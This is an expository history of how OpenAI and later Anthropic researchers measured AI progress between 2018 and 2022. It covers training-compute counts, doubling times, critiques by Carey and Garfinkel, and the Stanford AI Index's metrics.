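# Measuring AI progress as a policy project of lab researchers, 2018–2022

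## Who measured AI progress around 2018, and in what units

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers at the American laboratory OpenAI, and later at its offshoot Anthropic, published measurements of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). They measured the computation used to train AI systems, estimated how quickly algorithms were improving, and fitted formulas relating a system's size to its performance. They wrote for legislators and civil servants as well as engineers, and one of the quantities they popularised now appears in legislation as the threshold above which developers have legal duties.

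### OpenAI and its measurers

In 2018 OpenAI was a non-profit research company a little over two years old. That April its Strategy and Communications Director, Jack Clark, described its work to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018). OpenAI published algorithms and software tools, built systems that played the strategy game Dota 2, studied how to make AI safe, and worked on public policy. Its policy staff wrote reports (including one on malicious uses of AI, with many outside co-authors), answered government requests for information, and testified before Congress.

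OpenAI had also just published a charter, which committed it to making sure that artificial general intelligence, defined as highly autonomous systems that outdo people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI argued that advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough, and that it had to stay at the front of AI capabilities. So the people who measured AI progress worked inside one of the organisations producing it. Danny Hernandez, one of them, saw this as an advantage. In an interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* by Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), he said that a forecaster's scarcest resource is the time of good experts, and that a laboratory is the best place to get it. The drawback is that the figures came from an organisation with a large stake in how governments saw AI.

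Hernandez was a research scientist on OpenAI's Foresight team, which he described as mostly former physicists. He had previously worked as a data scientist at the video-streaming company Twitch and advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on forecasting. Dario Amodei, who became OpenAI's Vice President of Research and helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, worked with Hernandez on the 2018 count of training computation. Tom Brown co-wrote a 2020 study with Hernandez on how algorithms had improved. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a system's error from its size, data and computation. Clark took such findings to Washington and helped produce the AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University.

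At the end of December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project that would probably put research ahead of products. That project was Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. In May of that year Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million in funding, with Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela, until then OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, as president. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reports that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them. Clark, Brown, Kaplan and Hernandez all moved to Anthropic. Anthropic's announcement listed the work on scaling laws and on compute among its team's past research, although OpenAI had published both. It is fair to treat the measurements of 2018 to 2022 as largely the work of one group, first at OpenAI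 and then at Anthropic.

### Some vocabulary

A *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label or the opening of a sentence into a guess at the next word. The models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of long chains of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in those chains are the model's *parameters*. A computer sets them during *training* by repeatedly running examples through the model, comparing each output with the right answer, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The parameters normally stay fixed after that, and running the finished model for its users is called *inference*.

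Anyone who counts computation has to separate training from inference, because a developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time the model is used. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the blog post that began this line of work, said that most neural-network computation at the time already went into inference. It nonetheless dealt only with training, on the grounds that the computation used to train a single model was the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

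The *loss* is the error that training reduces. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next. If that probability was 1/2, the loss is −ln(1/2), or about 0.69; at 1/10 it is about 2.30, and at 1 it is zero. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that the model did not see in training. A lower average means better prediction, but it does not by itself show what the model can do.

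To measure AI progress, researchers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Everyone runs their system on the same tasks, so the scores are comparable.

### Measurement before 2018

The best-known benchmark of the 2010s was ImageNet, a collection of photographs on which systems had to name the object shown. It served as a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. A system could offer five labels per picture, and it erred if none of the five was right. Eckersley and Nasser, in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, recorded these results:

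| Year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 11.7 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The drop in 2012 came from AlexNet, a neural network, and led much of the field to adopt neural networks. Clark used the same series to explain AI progress to Congress, saying that accuracy had risen from about 85 percent to about 98 percent in five years, surpassing the people who had tested themselves on the task. The AI Index (2019) dates the first result better than human performance to 2015 and treats ImageNet as a proxy for broader progress in image recognition.

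Even with a single clean series, the measured speed of that progress depends on the arithmetic. The error fell by 9.4 percentage points between 2011 and 2012 but by only 0.7 points between 2016 and 2017, which is a sharp slowdown. As a share of the remaining error, the reductions were 36 percent and 25 percent, which is a much milder one. A benchmark with an error near 2 percent also has little room left to show improvement. The contest ended in 2017, although researchers went on using the photographs.

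A single benchmark also covers only one task. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group that works on digital technology, tried to address this in June 2017 by collecting benchmarks from the whole field. EFF said at the launch that there was no good single place to find the state of the art. It was mainly interested in policy, and wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start engaging with on legal, political and technical safety grounds. Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser built the collection as a public notebook of data and code, and invited machine-learning researchers to correct it.

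They arranged it in three levels. A *problem* is an important category of task, such as image classification. A *metric* is one way to test for it, usually with a particular dataset, and a problem may have several metrics or none. A *measurement* is one system's score on one metric on a given date, such as AlexNet's 16.4 percent on ImageNet in October 2012. Eckersley and Nasser also tagged some problems by difficulty relative to people, from those that most capable humans can solve to those that no human or human organisation can. They called human performance a "very arbitrary standard", though a familiar one.

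The notebook put results from image recognition, language tasks and Atari games in one place, but there was no agreed way of turning percentages correct, error rates and game scores into one rate of progress. Trends differed even among tests of roughly the same skill, such as ImageNet and two other sets of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the best score in the notebook rose from 80 percent in 2011 to 96.5 percent in February 2015, and no later entry beat it. On CIFAR-100 the best score was still climbing in 2016, when it reached 77 percent. ImageNet errors kept falling until the contest closed.

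The people who cared about such questions formed a small circle. Open Philanthropy, for which Hernandez had consulted, supported the EFF project. Eckersley and Nasser thanked Dario Amodei, Katja Grace and Michael Page for their advice, and OpenAI thanked Grace and Page for help with its post on compute. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* lists EFF among the suppliers of data to the first AI Index. According to a notice on EFF's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), the project was active during 2017 and has had no updates since. Much of the notebook's data had been typed in by hand, so keeping it current would have required continued manual work.

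Governments also did some piecemeal measuring. Clark told Congress that DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies of the US military and intelligence services, assessed particular aspects of AI through competitions and research grants, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was developing some standards and metrics. He also said that companies kept the performance of their self-driving cars secret and that robotics had no standard testing environments. Little information existed, he added, on how widely governments and firms had deployed AI, and hardly anyone was coordinating tests of its readiness for fields such as healthcare.

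### Three inputs, one of them easy to count

All these efforts measured outputs, meaning what AI systems could do, but inputs can be measured too. OpenAI named three that drive progress: better algorithms, data, and the computation available for training, which the field calls *compute*. This division predates OpenAI's post. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, calls the three an "AI triad" and notes that computer scientists had long used the division. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 still attributes recent advances to the same three inputs, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

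Of compute, data and algorithms, compute is the easiest to count because it comes in identical units. Multiplications can be counted the same way whether a model is learning to label photographs or to play Go, so one scale can hold both. Data has no such common measure, and it is not obvious whether a million labelled pictures are more or less data than a million games that a program plays against itself. Algorithmic ideas have no natural size, so researchers can only gauge them by their effects, such as how much compute they save.

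Hernandez thought the count of training compute showed that compute deserved some attention and that people could measure it well, but did not settle whether compute mattered more than algorithms or data. The count is useful partly because it helps explain why a new system beats an old one. An observer who knows how much compute went into each can start to judge whether the designers had a better idea or simply used more compute.

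Hernandez recognised that training compute was far from a good measure of AI progress. It is a precise number, but it stands in for something vague, and he called AI progress one of the fuzzier things he had ever tried to measure. A company that wants to maximise profit can record its revenue and costs, which bear directly on its goal, but nobody had comparable figures for AI progress.

### The units

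The basic unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines it as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on floating-point numbers. Floating point is the format computers usually use to store numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures how much computation a training run uses and is easily confused with *FLOP/s*, operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.

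Two counting conventions affect the totals. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum. Hardware often does both in one step, but OpenAI counted them as two operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* does the same, but warns that some software tools count the pair as one, so a reader who doesn't check can be off by a factor of two. OpenAI also counted every addition or multiplication equally, regardless of its numerical precision, and noted that this made "FLOP" a slight misnomer.

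Because training runs use so many operations, OpenAI reported them in *petaflop/s-days*. One petaflop/s is a speed of 10^15 operations per second, and a petaflop/s-day is the work done at that speed in one day. OpenAI compared it to the kilowatt-hour, which likewise multiplies a rate by a time to give an amount. A day has 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400 seconds, so:

1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

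OpenAI and Epoch AI both round this up to 10^20, which adds about 16 percent. That is small compared with OpenAI's margin of error, a factor of two to three.

Dividing a FLOP count by 8.64 × 10^19 converts it to petaflop/s-days. The International AI Safety Report estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, or about 1.16 million petaflop/s-days. Training runs of around one petaflop/s-day first appeared in about 2016, so in 2018 the unit still gave numbers that were easy to grasp. For today's models it gives millions, and plain FLOP in powers of ten has become more common.

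### Doubling times

Researchers usually express growth in compute as a *doubling time*, the period in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. If a quantity grows by some factor over a time t, the number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, and the doubling time T is:

T = t / log2(growth)

Moore's law is a simple example of a doubling time. It originally described the number of transistors on a chip, but Hernandez used it more loosely for computation per dollar, which doubled about every two years from 1960 until some time in the 2000s and more slowly afterwards. If a dollar buys 32 times as much computation as it did ten years ago, computation per dollar has doubled log2(32) = 5 times, so the doubling time T is 10 / 5 = 2 years.

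The formula can also be rearranged to give the growth over a period t from a doubling time T: growth = 2^(t/T). Over five and a half years, roughly the span of OpenAI's data, a two-year doubling time yields 2^2.75, or about a sevenfold increase, which is the figure in the current version of OpenAI's post. An earlier version, preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, put Moore's law at 18 months and the increase at twelvefold. Moore's law is loose enough that both versions are defensible, but the six-month difference in doubling time nearly doubles the result, and the gap widens the further the trend is extended.

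## 2018–2019: Counting the computation used to train AI systems

On 16 May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and compute*, in which Amodei and Hernandez estimated how much computation went into training well-known AI systems. They found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. They based this on a chart of fifteen systems and showed their calculations for most of them in an appendix.

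### What Amodei and Hernandez counted

A system qualified for the chart if it was relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for its time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. The fifteen systems included image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG, speech and translation systems from Baidu and Google, and game-playing programs such as DeepMind's DQN for Atari games, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero for Go, and OpenAI's Dota 2 player. Amodei and Hernandez gave no threshold for "a lot of compute", so nobody could rebuild the list from the criteria alone.

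"AI and Compute" measured the computation used to train a single model, rather than the simpler quantities of a single chip's speed or the biggest data centre's capacity. A chip's speed doesn't reflect how many chips developers use together, and a data centre usually runs many unrelated jobs. Compute per model depends on how many chips can usefully work on one model at once. That number was small in 2012, because the chips have to keep exchanging results and beyond some point extra chips add little. As researchers found ways around this limit, compute per model could grow far faster than chip speed.

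In one entry, OpenAI counted the 12,800 small networks in Neural Architecture Search as a single model. Google researchers had a program train these networks to find a good design, and OpenAI put the total at 22 petaflop/s-days. One of the networks alone would have needed about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than AlexNet.

### Two ways of estimating training compute

Where a paper described its network fully, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in the design:

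FLOP = (multiply-adds per example) × 2 × 3 × (number of examples) × (passes through the data)

The 2 is there because OpenAI counted a multiplication and an addition separately. The 3 covers the whole of a training step: running an example through the network takes one unit of work, and working out how to shift every parameter afterwards takes about two more. AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-adds per picture and went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times:

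0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 = 4.86 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI gave 4.7 × 10^17, presumably from unrounded inputs, which is 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

Where the paper left out such details, they worked from the hardware:

petaflop/s-days = (number of chips) × (speed of each in petaflop/s) × (days) × (utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed about a third for graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips built for computer graphics that suit neural networks because they do many multiplications at once. That figure came from OpenAI's own experience. AlexNet's designers reported that training took five to six days on two GPUs, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s:

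2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 1/3 = 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two results for AlexNet differ by about 7 percent. OpenAI published both estimates for four other systems as well (all figures in petaflop/s-days):

| System | Task | From operations | From chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Images | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech | 0.30 | 0.25 |
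| Neural Architecture Search | Network design | 22 | 31 |

The largest gap is a factor of 1.4, well within the factor of two to three that OpenAI claimed as its accuracy. But the check is slightly less independent than it looks, because Amodei and Hernandez assumed 50 percent utilisation for Deep Speech 2 instead of the usual third. At one third, the chip-time estimate would have been about 0.16, roughly half the other estimate. They may have had good reason for the higher figure, since Amodei had co-written the Deep Speech 2 paper and OpenAI made such exceptions where it had more specific information.

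The estimate for Google's translation system is the least certain of those published. OpenAI knew the chip time for a research version, but the production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times, which implies 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI took the geometric mean, about 32, and put the system at 79 petaflop/s-days. Using the mean could by itself make the estimate too high or too low by a factor of three. The appendix has no worked estimate for AlphaGo Zero, although the 300,000-fold figure depends on it. OpenAI said it had confirmed most of its calculations with the systems' authors.

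### From 300,000-fold to 3.4 months

A 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings (log2(300,000)). AlexNet dates from September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, 61 months later, which gives a doubling time of about 3.4 months (61 / 18.2). OpenAI calculated its doubling time from a line fitted through the whole chart rather than from these two end points.

The post at first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. In the copy of the original text that AI Impacts preserved, the chart's caption gives 3.43 months for the fitted line, so the later change to 3.4 looks like a correction of the rounding. Over five years, the change makes a large difference in the implied growth, raising it from about 145,000-fold to about 205,000-fold.

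Errors in the individual estimates matter less because the computation grew by five orders of magnitude. If OpenAI's estimates for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were each off by up to a factor of three, the true growth would be between 33,000-fold and 2.7 million-fold, but the doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's cofounder and chief technology officer, compared the growth in computation used to train AI systems to phone batteries going in six years from lasting one day to lasting 800 years (VentureBeat, *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence*, 2018).

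### Where the growth came from, and whether it could continue

OpenAI divided the history into four eras. Before 2012 researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning, and results like those on the chart were difficult to achieve. From 2012 to 2014 most used one to eight GPUs, for a total of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016 the large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs and reached 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days, mostly by giving each chip different training examples and pooling the corrections, a method with diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017 researchers loosened that limit by training on very large batches of examples, searching over many network designs at once, and having a network imitate the moves that a slower search had found, as AlphaGo Zero did. Faster connections between chips and Google's specialised chips also helped.

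Faster chips explain only part of the rise in training computation. Between 2012–2014 and the period that followed, the speed of a typical GPU rose about fivefold, while the number of GPUs in a large project rose tenfold or more. OpenAI concluded that the growth in computation came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

It gave several reasons why the growth might continue. Many start-ups were designing chips for AI, and developers could combine the new methods of parallel training. The largest runs used hardware bought for only single-digit millions of dollars, and companies already owned much larger fleets of chips for inference, some of which they could switch to training. But it also said that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit the efficiency of each one.

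OpenAI added that absolute limits were "far away" because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. However, if the amount of hardware doubled every 3.4 months and prices stayed the same, its cost would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in about five years. That is a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings.

OpenAI's forecast was cautious. It thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", but it did not predict that the trend would continue, and it said that past trends could not show how long the growth would last or what would happen meanwhile. OpenAI argued that the possibility of rapid increases in AI capabilities was enough reason to start work on safety and malicious use at once, because responsible policymaking requires foresight and governments should not be left to react late.

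Within weeks, Brockman presented the number to Congress with less caution. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he told two House subcommittees in June 2018 that OpenAI expected the trend to continue. He cited more than 45 hardware start-ups that OpenAI was tracking, and said that substantial yearly increases in compute were possible for at least five more years. Daniel Lipinski, a member of the committee, asked why Brockman took artificial general intelligence more seriously as a near-term prospect than did the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Brockman answered by citing the 300,000-fold increase, compared with the twelvefold increase he attributed to Moore's law, and said of such a system that "we can't rule it out". Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, replied that many in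 the field were mildly sceptical, because human intelligence is hard to imitate and nobody has properly defined it. He did not dispute the compute figures, but he and Brockman disagreed about what the compute would achieve.

### Could anyone afford the trend?

Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, research fellows at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, both responded in 2018 with guest posts for AI Impacts. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could pay for such growth.

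Carey started from the original 3.5-month doubling time, or roughly a tenfold rise in compute every year. The price of a unit of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on whether one used the recent rate or the long-run one, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary runs, at about $10 million. He set the ceiling on private spending at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. That is 2,000 times as much, or 3.3 tenfold increases, so companies would reach the ceiling in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend $200 billion if it committed 1 percent of GDP, as it had to the Manhattan Project, which would sustain the trend for five to six years. If new chips made compute a thousand times cheaper on top of the usual price decline, the trend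 could continue for another three to four years in either case. Carey concluded that the trend had between 3.5 and 10 years left, and stressed that these were upper limits.

He made a small error when allowing for falling prices, subtracting a yearly rate from a number of years. With the error corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years and the companies reach their ceiling after 3.5 to 4.2 years, which slightly strengthens his case.

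OpenAI's Brockman had told Congress that the trend would continue for five years on proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction because, by his figures, private companies would already have dropped out by then and a government could keep up for barely another year. OpenAI published no reply to this point, though Carey thanked Hernandez for discussing the post with him. CSET repeated the calculation in 2022 and projected that, if prices stayed constant, the cost of a single model would pass US GDP in June 2026.

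Carey was not reassured by the limit, because the trend would pass some striking milestones in the 3.5 years before companies ran out of money. A middling estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain is 10^18 operations per second, and eighteen years of that comes to about 7 million petaflop/s-days. If the trend continued until companies could no longer fund it, it would reach about 13 million by 2022. Carey reasoned that a machine with a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, and comparable data, might then learn to do what an eighteen-year-old can. Nobody knew how to write such an algorithm, and his sources' estimates of the brain's computation ranged over more than eleven orders of magnitude, so the milestone is much weaker evidence than the cost limit.

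### Do fast-growing inputs mean fast progress?

Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, accepted the figures but drew the opposite conclusion from most readers, who took the trend as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner than they had thought. The achievements of 2012 to 2017 were already known, and OpenAI's post had shown only that they had taken far more compute than people realised, so each unit of compute had produced less progress than people had believed. If compute was a main driver of progress, and Carey was right that its growth had to stop, progress would soon slow and the field would be less far along than enthusiasts expected.

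Garfinkel pointed out that observers of other fields normally reason this way. When the cost of developing drugs rises exponentially while the number of new drugs stays level, the pharmaceutical industry worries about its productivity. He thought that anyone who wanted to treat AI differently needed to justify doing so, and he sketched one possible argument. Perhaps a machine needs some minimum amount of compute, comparable to the brain's, before it can do much of what people do. If so, the growth rate would indicate how soon developers will reach that minimum, even if the returns so far have been poor. He doubted that anyone could establish every step of this argument, and thought that even then the data would only make the expected date somewhat earlier.

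*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, treats capability as the product of compute and the quality of algorithms. If compute is higher than people thought and capability is known exactly, then the algorithms must be worse than they thought, as Garfinkel argued. But nobody can measure capability exactly, so the higher compute might partly mean that the systems were more capable than they appeared. The reply grants that lowering the estimate of the algorithms is the better default, and it accepts Carey's limit on cost. Its optimism depends on the hope that compute will match the brain's before further increases become unaffordable.

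A commenter on that reply attributed the disagreement to different forecasting methods. People who project recent results forward should move their forecasts later when they learn that a temporary surge in spending produced those results, while people who forecast from a compute threshold should move theirs earlier. OpenAI's fifteen data points cannot be used to choose between the two methods because they do not include performance. Garfinkel's argument requires an estimate of how much a tenfold increase in compute improves a system, and in 2018 OpenAI could say only that within many fields more compute seemed to lead "predictably to better performance".

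### The effect of choosing heavy users of compute

In a final note, Garfinkel observed that the data described only the best-funded projects. Such data is sufficient if progress depends on what the single richest team can do, but of little use if it depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

The selection rule also affects the growth rate, as the post's own numbers show. The table below measures growth from AlexNet, at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, to various later systems. The AlphaGo Zero figure is the one Carey used, and the rest are OpenAI's.

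| Later system | Date | Petaflop/s-days | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 | 3.3 months |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 79 | 3.5 months |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 22 | 4.2 months |
| Xception (images) | October 2016 | 5.0 | 5.0 months |
| The transformer | June 2017 | 0.089 | 14.5 months |

The chart did not include the transformer, the Google network design on which later language models such as GPT-3 are built. OpenAI put it in a separate list of important results that had needed only modest compute, and training it took less compute than training the image classifier VGG had in 2014. A chart of the most influential papers might well have shown much slower growth. OpenAI acknowledged that important breakthroughs still happened with little compute and said that it was measuring only those that needed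 a lot. That is a fair answer as long as people describe the result as growth in the largest training runs, as OpenAI did in its opening sentence.

A trend based on fifteen points is fragile, even if it describes only the largest training runs. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use a broader set of systems and estimate a doubling time closer to six months. They caution against fitting lines to record-setting models because a few extreme cases are likely to dominate.

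### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019 OpenAI extended the series back to 1959. Hao (2019) reported the update for *MIT Technology Review* in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times*. OpenAI now had two doubling times, 24 months for the period before 2012 and 3.4 months for the period since, and the "seven times" in Hao's headline is the ratio between them.

Girish Sastry and his co-authors added ten older systems, beginning with the perceptron, an early neural network. Where they could, they rebuilt a model in code and had the computer count its operations. Old papers often omit hardware details, so OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of ten for these systems. From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly matching Moore's law. OpenAI thought the change around 2012 probably reflected both how much compute researchers could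 put to use and their willingness to spend on larger experiments, but said the data alone did not support a strong conclusion.

It also reported that the "AI winters", the periods when funding and interest collapsed, are barely visible in the series. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the count covers only systems that learn from data. It leaves out expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which attracted much of the investment in those decades, so a boom and bust in them could not have appeared on the chart.

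OpenAI remained "very uncertain" about future growth, saw many reasons why it could continue, and did not take up Carey's calculation. The addendum was more specific than the original post in recommending that policymakers consider giving more money to academic AI research, since some kinds of it were becoming more expensive. Clark had already presented the 300,000-fold figure to the House science committee that June and asked for new funding that would not come out of other research. He also told the committee that people are bad at imagining increases of that size, and that the technical weaknesses of AI systems would grow along with the compute unless developers found better algorithms.

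The count supports the claim that the largest experiments had become too expensive for most universities, but gives less support to the idea that academics needed such large budgets to do important work. OpenAI's list of results that used modest amounts of computation includes generative adversarial networks, a method of producing realistic images developed at the University of Montreal in 2014. It used less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days, about as much as AlexNet.

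## 2017–2022: Lab researchers and the Stanford AI Index

In November 2019, OpenAI extended its count of training computation back to 1959. A month later, the 3.4-month doubling time appeared in Stanford University's AI Index, alongside statistics on research papers, job advertisements and investment. The Index was an annual reference work for policymakers, researchers, executives and journalists. Jack Clark, by then OpenAI's policy director, sat on the committee that ran it.

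### Origins, committee and sponsors

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that documents the progress and effects of AI. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived the idea in 2017 and formed a steering committee with Clark, Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT. Shoham told Stanford News that people discussing AI were "flying blind" because they lacked data, and that the Index would give them "a fact-based measuring stick". *AI experts launch data index report*, the launch notice from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes an open, not-for-profit project.

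The committee had grown to nine by the second report. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) lists five academics from Stanford, Harvard and MIT, along with Perrault, Clark, James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute (the consultancy's research arm) and Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits. The same nine people oversaw the 2019 report, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published.

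Companies paid for much of the AI Index. The web page for the first edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report*, lists Google, Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as sponsors. By 2020 the list had changed. In *Measurement in AI Policy*, Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) thank McKinsey, Google, OpenAI, the language-model developer AI21 Labs, and the professional-services firms Genpact and PwC.

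OpenAI therefore supplied both money and a committee member, but it was not one of the Index's regular data partners. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) thanks some two dozen organisations for data and advice, including LinkedIn and the scientific publisher Elsevier, but not OpenAI. The report's OpenAI compute figures came from the company's public blog post.

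Clark also spoke for the Index in the press. In *The Artificial Intelligence Index*, a technology magazine article, Maguire (2020) interviewed him about the 2019 report. Clark kept his committee seat after leaving OpenAI, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists him as a member from Anthropic and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

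### What the annual reports counted

The first edition covered papers, course enrolment, start-ups, job openings, search terms and media mentions, along with technical results. In 2018 Shoham and colleagues sorted the metrics into "volume of activity", which covered how much people were doing with AI, such as taking courses or investing venture capital in start-ups, and "technical performance", which covered how well the systems worked. They conceded that the 2017 edition had focused heavily on North America, which they blamed on a shortage of partners elsewhere, and added more figures by country.

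The 2019 edition drew on three times as many datasets, and the emphasis went on shifting afterwards:

| Subject | 2018 | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Papers by region and sector; patents | Citations of papers and patents; women among authors | Notable models; data centres; speed at which patented ideas spread |
| Benchmarks | Image recognition; GLUE (language) | SuperGLUE (language); reading; school science questions | Mathematics; PhD-level science; agents that operate a computer |
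| Training | Speed of training | Time and cost of training; OpenAI's compute trend | Compute, energy and emissions |
| Economy | Start-ups; jobs; company surveys; robots | Hiring rates by country; private investment | Value of AI to consumers; employment of young programmers |
| Ethics | Gender balance among students and job applicants | Topics of 59 sets of ethical principles; news coverage | Responsible-AI benchmarks; documented incidents |

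No edition is dated 2020. According to Stanford HAI, the team greatly expanded the data for the 2021 edition and worked with more outside organisations to calibrate it.

Many of the metrics depended on what a supplier already collected. To count AI papers in Scopus, its database of scholarly publications, Elsevier chose roughly 800 search terms and trained a program to recognise such papers. Perrault and colleagues state that the Index had no part in choosing the terms. The Index counted only AI papers classed as computer science in 2017, but included AI papers in every field from 2018.

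The rule for dividing credit between countries can also decide which region leads when the gap is narrow. In Elsevier's Scopus data, Europe accounted for just over 27 percent of AI papers in 2018 and China for 28 percent. Those data count a paper once for every region its authors come from. Microsoft Academic Graph, the 2019 report's other source, splits each paper equally among the countries involved, so a paper with two American authors, one Chinese and one British gives each country a third of the credit.

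The AI hiring rate, based on LinkedIn data, was the share of a country's LinkedIn members who listed an AI skill and started a new job that year. Perrault and colleagues divided this share by the country's average for 2015–16, so Singapore's score of 3 in 2019 meant that its rate had tripled. They generally included a country only if LinkedIn covered about 40 percent of its workforce. They made exceptions for China and India because of their economic importance, but warned readers to treat the figures for those two countries with caution.

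Even within one edition, a figure could depend on the definition used. The 2019 highlights list AI's share of American job advertisements as 1.32 percent in October 2019 and, on another line, as 0.8 percent for 2019. The higher figure is close to the sum of the categories in the body of the report, such as machine learning, robotics and neural networks.

Figures also lost their context in press coverage. Shoham and colleagues found that Chinese papers with government-affiliated authors increased by 400 percent between 2007 and 2017, and those with corporate authors by 73 percent. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly AI Index 2018 machine learning report is required reading* (2018) reported the 400 percent increase as if it had all occurred in 2017.

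### Two opposite trends in the cost of training

In the body of the 2019 AI Index report, Perrault and colleagues correctly say that OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for compute applies to "the largest AI training runs". They credit OpenAI and summarise its two estimation methods. But the highlights at the front, which busy readers are most likely to see, leave out the restriction to the largest runs, on which the figure depends. The sentence there reads "Post-2012, compute has been doubling every 3.4 months."

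The wording also suggested that the trend had continued until the end of 2019, but OpenAI's data and the 300,000-fold increase printed next to the doubling time ran only to October 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months until December 2019, it would have grown about 50 million-fold since AlexNet (87 months, or 25.6 doublings). Perrault and colleagues did not print OpenAI's margin of error or Carey's calculation, made more than a year earlier, that companies would soon be unable to afford such growth.

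By contrast, other figures in the same chapter showed that training a system to a fixed standard was getting faster and cheaper. Training a large image classifier on rented cloud computers took about three hours in October 2017 and 88 seconds by July 2019, roughly 120 times less. Some of the speedup could have come from using more machines at once, but the cost fell by a similar factor. For a system that answers questions about a passage of text, the cost of training to a fixed score fell from $8 to 57 cents by December 2018.

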